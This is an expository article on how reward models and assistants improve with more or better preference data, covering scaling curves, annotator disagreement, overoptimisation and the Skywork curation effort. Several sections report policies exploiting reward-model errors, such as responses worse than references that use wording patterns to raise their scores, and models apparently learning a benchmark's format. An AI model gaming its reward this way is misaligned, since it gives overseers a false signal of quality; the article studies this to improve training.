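To measure scaling, they trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the pre-training task and fitted the curve

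L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where L is the loss on held-out texts and N is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 3%, and a model ten times as large has a loss about 9% lower. A second curve, for training computation, has an exponent of −0.0342, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 8%. Both curves fit closely, but five models are few, and all of them are smaller than the 1.8-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions that the team released.

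The loss in this equation measures how well the model recognises a writer, and N is not the number of labels, so the curve cannot show what more human preference data would achieve. It also doesn't show that a model that recognises writers better will predict human choices better. According to the equation, going from 1.8 billion to 7 billion parameters should lower the loss from 0.36 to 0.34, but the two released models performed about the same on tests of human preference.

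POLAR predicted preferences much better than earlier reward models. On science and mathematics questions, the larger version was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model. But POLAR compares each response with a reference answer. Versions that also used reference answers but learned only from the human rankings remained competitive on these tests, so pre-training probably explains little of the advantage there. Dou and colleagues found a clearer benefit from pre-training when they used the reward models to train policies.

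### A curve that levels off

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince et al., 2026) found that more labels stopped helping beyond a certain point. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model scores web texts on six educational criteria, such as factual accuracy and clear structure. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of texts and gave a probability that one was better, and the model learned to predict these probabilities.

| Pairs | Loss on held-out pairs |
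|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 0.264 |
| 200,000 | 0.245 |
| 300,000 | 0.245 |
| 400,000 | 0.244 |

Up to 200,000 pairs, the loss almost exactly follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.10. Extrapolating from those first three points gives a loss of 0.229 at 400,000 pairs, but the measured loss was 0.244. A developer who relied on that extrapolation would have paid for twice as many labels with almost no reduction in loss.

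Disagreement between people can't explain this, because one language model supplied all the labels. The limit came partly from the model trained on them. Trained on the same 200,000 pairs, a newer model with 4 billion parameters predicted 91.7% of the judge's choices, compared with 89.5% for the smaller model. The larger model comes from a different family, so its size may not be the only reason. Garrod and colleagues varied the number of pairs only for the smaller model, so it is unclear whether the larger one would have kept improving beyond 200,000.

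The case is also narrow because a single judge applies fixed criteria. Its preferences are probably easier to learn than the varied preferences of many people. With human preference data, the loss may level off much later or at a much higher value.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Because annotators disagree, even a perfect reward model would mispredict at least about one in six of the InstructGPT labels. That estimate assumes that the same share p of people would choose the more popular response in every pair, so that two people agree with probability

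a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the highest possible accuracy:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The other extreme is a dataset in which everyone agrees on some pairs and people split evenly on the rest. The highest possible accuracy then equals the agreement rate, *a*. Real datasets lie between the two extremes, so an agreement rate gives a range for the highest possible accuracy.

| Annotators and task | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
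|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, summaries of Reddit posts | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| OpenAI labellers, summaries of news articles | 66.9% | 67% to 79% |
| OpenAI contractors, responses for InstructGPT | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |

A reward model could agree with labellers more often than they agree with one another. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another. This makes the model about as good as one more labeller, but a model that predicted the majority's choice could do up to 12 points better.

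Agreement also depends on the task and on how the developer manages the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their own idea of a helpful answer, and the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time. Meta's results for Llama 2 showed that some pairs are also much harder than others.

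Disagreement puts a floor under the loss as well. If 84% of people would choose the same response in every pair, the lowest possible loss is

−0.84 × ln 0.84 − 0.16 × ln 0.16 ≈ 0.44

This floor has the same role as E in the Chinchilla equation, but researchers can measure it directly by asking several people about the same pairs. It also leaves little room for improvement, since a model that guesses at random has a loss of only 0.69.

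Random mistakes in the training labels do much less harm than the same mistakes in a test, because they tend to cancel out over many pairs. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn a preference equally well, or about 2.2 times as many when e = 16%. A reward model can therefore become more reliable than the people who labeled its training data. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86% on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, on which people averaged 75%.

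Mistakes that annotators share do not cancel out. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce this preference. A reward model can also exaggerate a tendency, such as a preference for longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues showed people summaries that an editor had improved by shortening, they preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, compared with only 62.6% for the reward model.

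### Finding the cause of a flat curve

If a reward model stops improving on a test, the labels may be noisy, the test may be biased or the model may be too small. Each problem has a different remedy, and a developer can tell them apart by changing the labels, the test and the model size one at a time.

To check whether noise in the test labels is limiting the score, a researcher can collect several new labels for each test pair and calculate the highest score that the noise allows. If the model is already close to that limit, more training data cannot raise its score much. If adding training data leaves the score flat against single labels but raises it against the majority's choice, noise was hiding the progress.

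Training on the same number of cleaner pairs tests the effect of noise in the training data. Wang and colleagues did something similar by removing pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the forum's vote. On one set of tests, this raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange, which suggests that noise was a serious problem on Quora and a minor one on Stack Exchange. The method is imperfect because it keeps only pairs that match the existing model's rankings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests data quality on a larger scale.

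Judging the same reward models in different ways can reveal a biased test. Wang and colleagues used WorldPM to choose the best of 256 responses and had language models judge the results on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to look for concise answers, scores improved until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best answer from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs. Depending on which benchmark they used, developers would reach very different conclusions about how much data is worth collecting.

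Researchers can check whether a model is too small by training a larger one on the same pairs, as Garrod and colleagues did. If the larger model improves and the smaller one does not, the labels still contain something to learn. WorldPM shows this pattern on the tests with correct answers.

These checks also narrow down why WorldPM's subjective curves are flat. The models had not stopped learning, because their accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept rising with more data. Noise in the test labels doesn't fully explain the result on the Chatbot Arena votes either. Without any forum data, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy there rose from 64.8% with the 7,000 pairs of HelpSteer2 to 68.1% with the 800,000 of RLHFlow, so the ceiling set by noise must be above 65%. More likely, forum voters and chatbot users want different things from an answer. Training on growing slices of Chatbot Arena's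 own votes would test this, since the loss should fall if it is true.

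## Does the assistant improve with more preference data?

A better reward model does not guarantee a better assistant. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well the reward model ranks ordinary responses, but training pushes the policy towards the responses with the highest scores. Some of these are good, but the reward model overrates others, and longer training finds more of both kinds.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the policy's responses improve in score, the share of the improvement that is real is

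variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the model's error has the same variance as true quality, the model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but only half of the improvement in its scores is real. Halving the variance of the error raises accuracy to about 80% and the real share of the improvement to two thirds.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula and note that random error of this kind can never make quality fall while the score rises. In their experiments, however, quality does eventually fall, which they attribute mainly to the policy drifting away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training pairs, for example, the policy may keep adding text after it stops helping.

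### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, instead of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those pairs. The proxies had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores to see when the proxy score rose without a gain in the gold score.

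They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-N does not change the model, but it changes which responses come out, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The best of 1,000 responses corresponds to a K of 5.9, and the best of 60,000 to 10.0. Writing d for √K, they found that the gain in gold score follows

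- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors undo the improvement. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

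Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula fits well, but so does a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact equation.

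Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't help, but making one pass over four times as many comparisons helped a lot. Repeating data works much better in pre-training.

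Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not find a clean formula for how the coefficients α and β change with the amount of data. Their labels were free of noise, and the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so these models may share blind spots that people would notice. The set-up also leaves out overoptimisation that matters in practice and arises because people's labels do not always match what they want.

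### A limit from the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues propose the missing formula for data by treating post-training as choosing the best of many random draws. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has no information about rewards gets the average. The best of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2σ above the average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9σ above it.

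A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, the policy has about 2pM to choose from.

The proof puts a ceiling on Z, the amount by which the best of these responses exceeds the average. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(tZ) is at most one plus the sum of e^(t × reward) over the suitable responses, with rewards measured from the average. The expected value of each term in the sum is e^(t²σ²/2), so the expected value of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

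average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ. A similar argument limits what a policy can gain within a KL budget of K. Together they give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(ln(1 + 2pM), K))

Either the number of preference comparisons or the KL budget, K, can limit how much the assistant improves. With few comparisons, a larger budget only lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes. Extra comparisons don't help if the budget is small. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to K.

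They also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. Choosing the best response gives a gain of roughly σ√(ln 2M) when all responses suit the prompt, which is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of √2. Noisy labels do not change the upper limit, but approaching it may take more comparisons.

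The theory's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent, so that a label on one response gives no information about any other. A real reward model can learn a general rule, such as that an answer with a false proof is bad, and apply it to responses nobody has compared. The share p only crudely accounts for this. The theorem therefore doesn't prove a limit on real reward models, and the case for the formula depends on how well it fits experiments.

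### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a fixed 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, which they grouped into 300 pairs. They enlarged the training set by adding prompts, each with all 300 of its pairs, from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

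They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used the proxy to choose one of N responses, for many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold score. The next table shows how well four formulas fit these peaks for the smallest proxy. R² is the share of the variation that a formula explains. The last column uses the formulas to compare the gain from another 500-fold increase in data, to 150 million comparisons, with the gain from the 500-fold increase in the experiment.

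| Gain grows in proportion to | R² | Next 500-fold increase, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.77 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 1 |
| √M | 0.803 | 22 |
| M | 0.571 | 500 |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 1.02. The next 500-fold increase adds only 0.79.

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They distinguish much less clearly between the two logarithmic formulas, because √(ln M) is almost a straight line against ln M over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies but could not separate the formulas for the smallest. When the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The choice matters little for planning, because under either formula a developer who has collected 300,000 comparisons should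 expect no more improvement from the next 150 million than from the first 300,000.

The experiment did not include the kind of curve that describes pre-training, in which the error above a floor shrinks as a power of the amount of data. The equivalent formula for a gain is a − b/M^β, which levels off at a. When β is small, this curve is also nearly straight when plotted against ln M across a 500-fold range, so the results do not show that preference data follow a different law from text.

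The units differ as well. Aouad and colleagues measure gains in standard deviations of the gold score, pre-training curves show the average error in predicting a token, and WorldPM's power laws describe the error of a reward model. Both preference data and text have diminishing returns, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether a tenfold increase in one is worth more than a tenfold increase in the other. To compare them, a researcher would have to measure both on the same scale, such as how often people prefer the resulting assistant.

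The experiment's conditions were favourable. One model supplied all the labels, so there were no disagreements between people with different tastes. The gold scores also showed the best N, which a real developer would not know. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the true rewards were skewed rather than normal, so the fit does not depend on the rewards being exactly normal.

They also used responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. They either chose among those responses or reweighted them to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL budget worked out for one can't be used for the other.

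### Results from trained assistants

Other studies trained the policy and tested the finished assistant, but most of them increased something other than the number of preference labels. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied five quantities separately in *Does RLHF Scale?*. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts used for reinforcement learning on ByteDance's models in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ettinger and colleagues did vary the number of preference pairs while developing Olmo 3.

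| Study | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | reward-model data: questions, or solutions per question | better choices in best-of-N |
| Hou and colleagues | prompts for the policy, to over 200,000 | quick early gains, then very little |
| Hou and colleagues | responses per prompt, 1 to 16 | most of the gain by 4 |
| Hou and colleagues | reward model, 9 to 32 billion parameters | average score 52.3 to 53.5 |
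| Hou and colleagues | policy, 9 to 200 billion parameters | gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% to 1.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | prompts for the policy, 1 to 6 million | no gain |
| Shen and colleagues | share of the new prompts used, 10% to 20% or 50% | lower scores |
| Ettinger and colleagues | preference pairs for DPO | two tests peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 |

Only the first and last rows concern preference data. New prompts for the policy carry no human labels. If extra prompts stop helping, the policy may have gained all it can from this reward model, and a reward model trained on more labels might improve it further.

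The study in the first row, by Hou and colleagues, used 11,000 mathematics questions. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than having fewer questions with more solutions each, and the benefit of adding questions showed no sign of levelling off. This is encouraging for developers who collect more varied data, but it may not apply to matters of taste, because a solution in mathematics is right or wrong.

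Their results on chat were less encouraging. They removed the mathematics and reasoning questions from AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, and found that the 9-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than the 32-billion one. They suspect the larger model learned the noise in the preference labels. Training on 16 responses per prompt also lowered the AlignBench score.

Part of the plateau seems to come from the training method. On reasoning questions, Hou and colleagues raised scores much more by using the reward model to choose among several responses than by using it to train the policy, so training did not make full use of the information in the reward model. Larger policies could be expected to benefit less, since they have fewer mistakes left to correct and the reward model was not scaled up with them. Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters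 gained less than one with 1.2 billion, though their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Shen and colleagues investigated why five million extra prompts had not helped. On most tasks, their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the response as better. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns of wording that raised their scores. The new prompts had mostly given the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model.

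They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and added them to the original million. A policy of about 25 billion parameters trained on this mixture kept improving between 2,000 and 4,000 training steps, while one trained on the original prompts alone levelled off. Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results. But each larger share also included prompts with higher scores, where the reward model was less reliable, so this does not show that quantity itself does harm. Adding more prompts of equal difficulty would be a fairer test of quantity.

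In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on the chat test AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, peaked as preference pairs were added. Beyond about 100,000 pairs, more data did nothing or made the model worse. Ettinger and colleagues therefore treat the size of the dataset as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. The data were still very useful up to that point. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, DPO as a whole raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3 and the ZebraLogic score from 18.0 to 28.4.

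In DPO, however, each extra pair also adds training, which usually moves the policy further from where it started. The peak could have occurred because the later pairs contained nothing new, or because the policy had moved too far, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Ettinger and colleagues describe the remedy as early stopping, which fits the second explanation. Comparing models trained on different numbers of pairs at the same KL divergence would help to show which explanation is right. Language models, not people, labelled these pairs, so the peak is weak evidence of how many human judgements a developer could use.

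The kind of prompt also mattered. When Ettinger and colleagues held the total at 100,000 pairs and devoted half to programming, scores on programming tests fell.

### Do fresh pairs escape the plateau?

Developers can retrain the reward model on new pairs from the current policy, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

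R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term is the benefit of the fresh data. By this equation, the policy can go k times as far before its quality peaks, and the gain at the peak is k times as large. More rounds would then avoid the plateau, but this cannot hold for long, since a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the gain. The equation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the equation to fail once the rounds became too short, but did not test this.

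The theory of Aouad and colleagues gives less reason for optimism. It assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. If instead the winner of each comparison is next compared with a new response, then after M noiseless comparisons the last winner is the best of M + 1 responses, and the gain is about σ√(2 ln M). That is at most about 40% more than the gain from ranking a fixed set, and it still grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M. But in this model the new responses are no better on average than the old ones, whereas a policy in training should write better responses each round.

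In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each round, the current policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

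In the first round, the gold score collapsed as the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below that of the starting policy. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the reward model was trained on only the 1,000 newest pairs. This is the best evidence for fresh data, because both rounds used the same number of labels and only their source differed. Pooling the pairs from all four rounds worked better still. Keeping old reward models and averaging their scores did not match pooling, although it came close with reward models of 160 million parameters.

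For most methods, the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The formula of Aouad and colleagues predicts some slowing for any growing dataset, whether or not the data is fresh. With 1,000 pairs added each round, √(ln M) rises by 0.13 in the second round, 0.07 in the third and 0.05 in the fourth. The gains might last longer if a developer doubled the number of pairs in each round.

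Wolf and colleagues also did not train a reward model on 4,000 pairs that all came from the starting policy, so the advantage of pooling could be due to the larger number of pairs alone. Their first round had only 1,000 pairs, fewer than the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much at all, so a developer who already has a million comparisons may not see a similar improvement.

When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy in each round, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, even with new preference labels on its own responses. By then its responses had become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range to choose from. The most reliable method was to restart from the original policy in every round and change only the reward model.

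## Is better preference data worth more than more of it?

Each extra preference pair tends to help less than the one before, so a developer may do better to improve the pairs than to collect more. The developer can have annotators label pairs more accurately, use clearer and more varied prompts, and choose responses whose differences teach the model something useful.

### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

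The largest public experiment on this question is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from Skywork AI. The company gathered 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. The company kept 26 million pairs and used them to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The work began with about 80,000 pairs and grew to just under a million over eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

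1. Annotators checked a small set of pairs with the help of notes by language models, which described the task and what a good answer needed.
2. The team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
3. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, a program looked up eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. A pair it got right with 90% confidence brought in only one.
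4. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples that people had checked.

No annotators helped filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Two reward models checked the existing labels: the best one from the eight rounds, and one trained only on human-checked pairs. Language models judged many of the doubtful cases.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported 10 to 70 cents each, the labels cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Meta had collected more than ten times as many human comparisons for Llama 2.

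### Uncurated pairs against curated ones

The team compared curated and uncurated data on an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. A model trained with 12 million added uncurated pairs did not beat the starting model. The next table shows the average score on six reward-model benchmarks during the eight rounds.

| Data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
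| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the labels of rejected pairs added four points with human guidance. Without that guidance, it added only 0.3 points after eight rounds, presumably because the models often chose the wrong labels to reverse.

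Many of the original labels seem to have been wrong. People who checked a sample from the automatic stage agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. If these rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and 14 million rejected ones, about 41% of the original labels were wrong. By the formula for random errors, a developer would need about 33 times as many labels as it would if they were all accurate, so 12 million uncurated pairs should be about as useful as 360,000 accurate ones.

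An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. By a rough estimate, the early collection should have been large enough to help if its errors cancelled out. The estimate changes quickly as the error rate approaches one half, but it suggests that many of the errors lean the same way. In early trials, the Skywork team found that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text format.

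The smaller model had more data as well as better data. It learned from 290,000 pairs, while the 70-billion-parameter model learned from only about 80,000, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The comparison therefore does not show quality replacing quantity, although the figure of 1.8% makes it look that way.

### What people add to machine-written labels

Language models make labels very cheap. In a budgeting example, Skywork assumes that a human-checked label costs 50 cents, a label from models guided by human examples costs 5 cents, and automatic filtering costs 1 cent per pair. With $50,000, a developer could check 100,000 pairs by hand, have guided models label one million, or automatically filter five million.

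The Skywork team ran one round of curation in several ways to see how much each kind of label helped. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Human curation raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model.

A separate experiment tested how the annotators worked:

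| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes by language models | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The team used a different batch of pairs for each method, and the choice of batch alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain is therefore too small to show that unaided annotators helped. Most of the benefit came from annotators who used language models and other tools but made the final decision themselves.

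The team also relabelled human-checked pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones. Objective pairs involve facts, mathematics or code, while subjective ones depend more on taste.

| Labelled by | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
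| Same, with similar checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is biased towards the last two methods, because the labels they had to match came from people who also used language models. Even so, the results suggest giving language models a larger role on objective pairs, where adding them to human judgement raised agreement by six points, than on subjective pairs, where it raised agreement by only one. The team found models more efficient and reliable than annotators at checking mathematics and code, where few annotators are experts in every topic.

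The same division appears when the team's whole panel of language models acts as a judge. The panel chose the correct answer in 89.6% of pairs with a verifiable answer, compared with 87.2% for the best trained reward model. On Chatbot Arena votes, the reward model scored 79.8% and the panel 75.7%.

Machine-written labels also carry the biases of the models that write them. The Skywork team noticed strong biases that differed from model to model, so it randomised the order of the two responses and combined several models' votes. These steps help against the biases of a single model, but not against a preference that all the models share, such as one for longer answers.

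RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model. The earlier 70-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs for which GPT-4o had rated how much better the chosen response was. It picked the better answer in 80% of pairs with matching styles, but in only 54% of pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 95% and 86.5% on the same two kinds of pairs. But a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored 85.7% and 70.1%, so curation can't be the only reason style misled the Llama model less often.

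The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Newer models might do better without human help than the gain of 0.1 points suggests.

### Overlap with the tests, and results from trained assistants

High benchmark scores can also come from training data that overlaps with the test. Skywork's earlier dataset of 80,000 pairs shared prompts with RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that retraining on a cleaned version did not lower the overall score. For the new collection, the team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A later search for shorter runs found no further overlap.

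Such searches can miss a paraphrased question. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for another sign that the models had learned the test. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench, which tests whether models can judge which answer is correct, tell the model to write its answer letter five times at the end. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which response is correct.

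Four Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The version trained on all 40 million pairs, including those with reversed labels, lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. That put it behind the version trained on 26 million pairs, which scored 70.1%. The extra 14 million pairs may have taught the model the format of this test more than how to judge answers. Wang considers the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Skywork had not released the training data, so nobody outside the company could check it.

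Overlap is a less likely explanation for the results on RewardBench 2, which came out in June 2025 with new prompts written by people. The model trained on 26 million pairs scored 84.1%, compared with 76.5% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The model trained on 26 million pairs still led the public ranking when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it for bias in March 2026.

Wang also objected that the Skywork team had not used its reward models to train an assistant. A version of the report with this experiment gives average scores on four chat tests:

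| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Then RLHF with Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Or RLHF with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official assistant from the model's developer | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The new reward model produced better assistants in both cases, while the older one made the Llama model worse. This is good evidence that the complete dataset is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from quality and how much from quantity, because the new reward model was trained on cleaner data and several hundred times as much of it. Training a third assistant with a reward model built on the uncurated pairs would help to separate the two effects.

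### Examples to imitate and pairs to compare

The best-known argument for small datasets comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference data. In 43% of comparisons, people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it what style to answer in.

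*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this with growing numbers of examples. A few were enough to teach the style of an answer, but accuracy on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising roughly as a power law, so a thousand examples can be far too few for reasoning.

The model learns to imitate LIMA's demonstrations, so they have to be good. A preference pair can be useful even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta.

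The first test of this used a feature that is easy to count. A small Llama model used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The model had learned from the pairs whether to add or remove headings, and it went far beyond any example. This is useful when the pairs differ in quality but dangerous when they reward a superficial feature.

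Effects on general ability were much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of responses written by weaker models. Its average score on eight tests was 63.9 before this training. Imitating the better responses lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues then replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the original recipe, large models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost about $10,000. They instead had a 3-billion-parameter model write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model write every rejected one, with no judge. The resulting assistant matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 tests. Writing the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

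DPO depends on the difference between two responses, so mistakes shared by the models that wrote them can largely cancel out. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, where the difference between two weak teachers can move a student in the right direction even if each teacher alone would mislead it. In practice, the better response must not be much worse than what the model being trained can write. Above that threshold, the gap between the two responses matters most.

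These cheap labels worked, while Skywork's 12 million uncurated pairs did not. Model size is an unreliable guide to which response in a single pair is better, but every pair favours the same model, which is usually the better one. Skywork's pairs, by contrast, came from more than 40 sources that followed different standards and could contradict one another. The Tülu result is weaker evidence about matters of taste, though, because many of the 11 tests have correct answers.

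### Which differences teach the most?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to reason best from pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on every combination of right and wrong answers, using solutions that one smaller model had written for 3,500 mathematics problems.

The model's average score on mathematics rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones worked best, but training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones also improved the score. Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning. Alternatively, training on these solutions may help a little whichever one the label favours. Because the score improved even with the labels reversed, the result is weak evidence about what the model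 learns from the labels. It also conflicts with the experiments of Geng and colleagues, where reversing the labels did harm.

They also took all the rejected responses from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Scores on mathematics hardly changed, but scores on science and programming rose steadily. The wider gap between chosen and rejected responses may explain this, but the chosen responses also got better, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

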